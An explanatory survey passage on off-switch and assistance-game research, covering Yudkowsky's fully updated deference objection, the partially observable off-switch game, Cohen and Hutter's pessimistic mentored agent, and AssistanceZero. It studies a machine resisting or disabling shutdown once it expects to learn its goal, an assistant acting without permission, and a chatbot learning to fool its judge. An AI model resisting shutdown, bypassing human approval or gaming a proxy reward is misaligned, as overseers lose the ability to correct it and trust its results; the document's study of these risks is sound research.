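Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection that applies even to a machine that reasons perfectly. In *updated deference*, his article on what he calls the problem of fully updated deference, the machine can prevent the shutdown, learn what it needs to know, and then act, which is not an option in the Off-Switch Game.

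Suppose a machine thinks people want red paperclips, blue paperclips or yellow staples, each with probability one third. It gets a reward of 1 for making the right item and 0 for either of the others, so if it guesses, its expected reward is 0.33. If people switch it off, they will carry on without it and achieve something worth, say, 0.5 under the correct reward function. The machine therefore prefers being switched off to guessing. But if it can stay on and learn which item people want before making one, it can expect a reward of 1, so it resists being switched off. It can resist before it has finished learning, because it already foresees that it will learn.

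A machine can be uncertain about its reward and still consider only rewards that people don't want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine needs people only until they have told it the colour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. If the robot can find out about B by itself with an error rate of $d$, that is worth $0.5-d$, while asking is worth $0.5-e$, so it keeps deferring only while people are the more reliable source.

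Yudkowsky considers ways to make the uncertainty last. Designers could try to make the machine believe that watching people will never reveal which candidate is correct. But the machine defers because it expects people to act well according to the correct candidate, and if their behaviour depends on which candidate that is, the machine can learn the answer by watching them. If people would do the same thing under every candidate, and that thing is fairly good under all of them, a capable machine can probably find something better under all of them. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the machine then maximises the average reward across the candidates.

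If the true reward function is among the candidates and the machine's model of people is right, full updating isn't a problem. The machine ends up with the right goal, and switching it off would be a mistake. The objection matters when the true reward is missing, as with the paperclips, or when the machine's model of people is wrong. The machine then becomes confident of a wrong goal and loses the uncertainty that made it defer, even though people now need to be able to switch it off.

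Russell replied that a rule for learning human values is much easier to get right than a written list of them, just as an algorithm for square roots is easier to write than the root of a trillion-digit number. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* quotes Yudkowsky's answer. He accepts that this is progress towards a machine that never needs correcting, but argues that if the rule leads to the wrong goal, the machine is no more willing to shut down than if it had been given that goal directly. Yudkowsky seems right on this narrower point. Uncertainty supports deference while a machine is learning, but it can't be the only safeguard against having taught it the wrong thing.

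Some uncertainty returns with each new user, such as whether that user will like reply A. This gives the chatbot a reason to defer to each user about their own replies, but no reason to let an overseer shut it down.

### When the machine knows things that people don't

In the Off-Switch Game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has a program that might do it. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the program is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

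| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person can't tell which kind of code it has. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only with modern code. This is worth 1.75, because the person can now infer from a request that the code is modern. So the assistant does better by sometimes acting without permission, even though it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational.

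If the assistant could report which kind of code it has, always waiting would be worth 2, the highest value possible here. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer without losing any value if it can tell the person everything it has observed, or if the person already knows it. Conversely, an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

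Between these extremes, more information can reduce deference. In a second version of the example, there are three operating systems, and at first the person knows only whether theirs is a version 1 or a version 2. The assistant's best policy is then to wait every time, which is worth 1. If the person learns the exact version, always waiting is worth 1.17, but running one kind of code without asking is worth 1.33. Because the assistant then asks only about the other kind, its request tells the person which kind of code it is, and they now know enough to make a good decision about it. Letting the assistant send a few more messages, but not enough to report everything, can also make it defer less.

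These results show that a designer who wants both a high reward and dependable deference should let the assistant fully explain what it knows. That may be hard when the assistant has observed far more than a person can read. The results don't show that the assistant harms anyone, since bypassing the person raises the reward that the person and the assistant share.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines deference with the worst-case planning described earlier. The agent has a probability distribution over world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of those models.

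A mentor, who may be a person, can choose actions for the agent. To decide whether to hand over control, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, as in Thompson sampling. It then estimates how much reward the mentor would get if both models were correct. The agent hands over control if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

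Suppose reply C always earns 0.6, and reply B earns 1 with probability 90% and 0.1 with probability 10%. At a threshold of 95%, the agent has to consider both possibilities for B, so it compares B's worst case of 0.1 with C's 0.6 and chooses C. If the mentor would give B, the agent has a 90% chance of drawing the model in which B earns 1, which is 0.4 more than the worst-case value of its own choice. It then hands over control if a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time, so it hands over control 18% of the time overall. When it does, it learns about B from the result without having chosen to take the risk itself.

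Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause any given kind of event that has never happened before, even if the designers never described or thought of it. For any such event, one world-model matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience can't count against this model before the event happens. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the model under consideration, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or lets the mentor decide.

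This partly answers the problem of fully updated deference. The agent stops asking once it has learned enough, as Yudkowsky predicts of any learner, but it remains cautious about new kinds of events. Disabling its own off switch is such an event if no agent has ever done so before.

This guarantee has serious drawbacks, though. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most $(1-\beta)$ divided by the prior probability of the model that predicts disaster. If that prior is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance below 1% requires a threshold $\beta$ above 99.999999%. An agent that cautious would also take many other unlikely dangers seriously. Letting the mentor make every decision for a period can lower the required threshold. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would also avoid being the first to do something wonderful. The proofs give no limit on how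 long the agent will depend on its mentor, and the agent can be run only with very simple sets of world-models.

### Training assistants in these games

Researchers now call the cooperative game an assistance game. For years, they could solve these games only with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct action on a block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

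A standard learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting. In their own method, a neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search algorithm uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

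The network also needs a realistic simulated person to train with. Simulated people who built as efficiently as possible behaved nothing like real players. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. The table shows how well different assistants performed with this simulated person on houses that weren't used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
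|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions when building with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The assistant learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

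The assistant treats a correction as information about the goal, which is a small example of the behaviour that Russell's argument predicts. The experiment doesn't test the harder cases, because the assistant had no off switch to disable and its candidates included every possible house, and therefore the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare the assistant with one trained by RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

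*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds of a game. The assistant sees the human's action and the reward they earn together, but not the preference behind the action, so it can't work out what a different response would have earned. The paper introduces a form of regret that measures how well the two do together.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a chatbot in this way. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the chatbot, the chatbot would talk to it over several turns, and another language model would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. Asking questions could help the chatbot score well, and it would gain less from fooling the user because the judge would be given the real task. But the judge's verdict would itself be a proxy reward, so the chatbot could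 still score well by learning to fool the judge.
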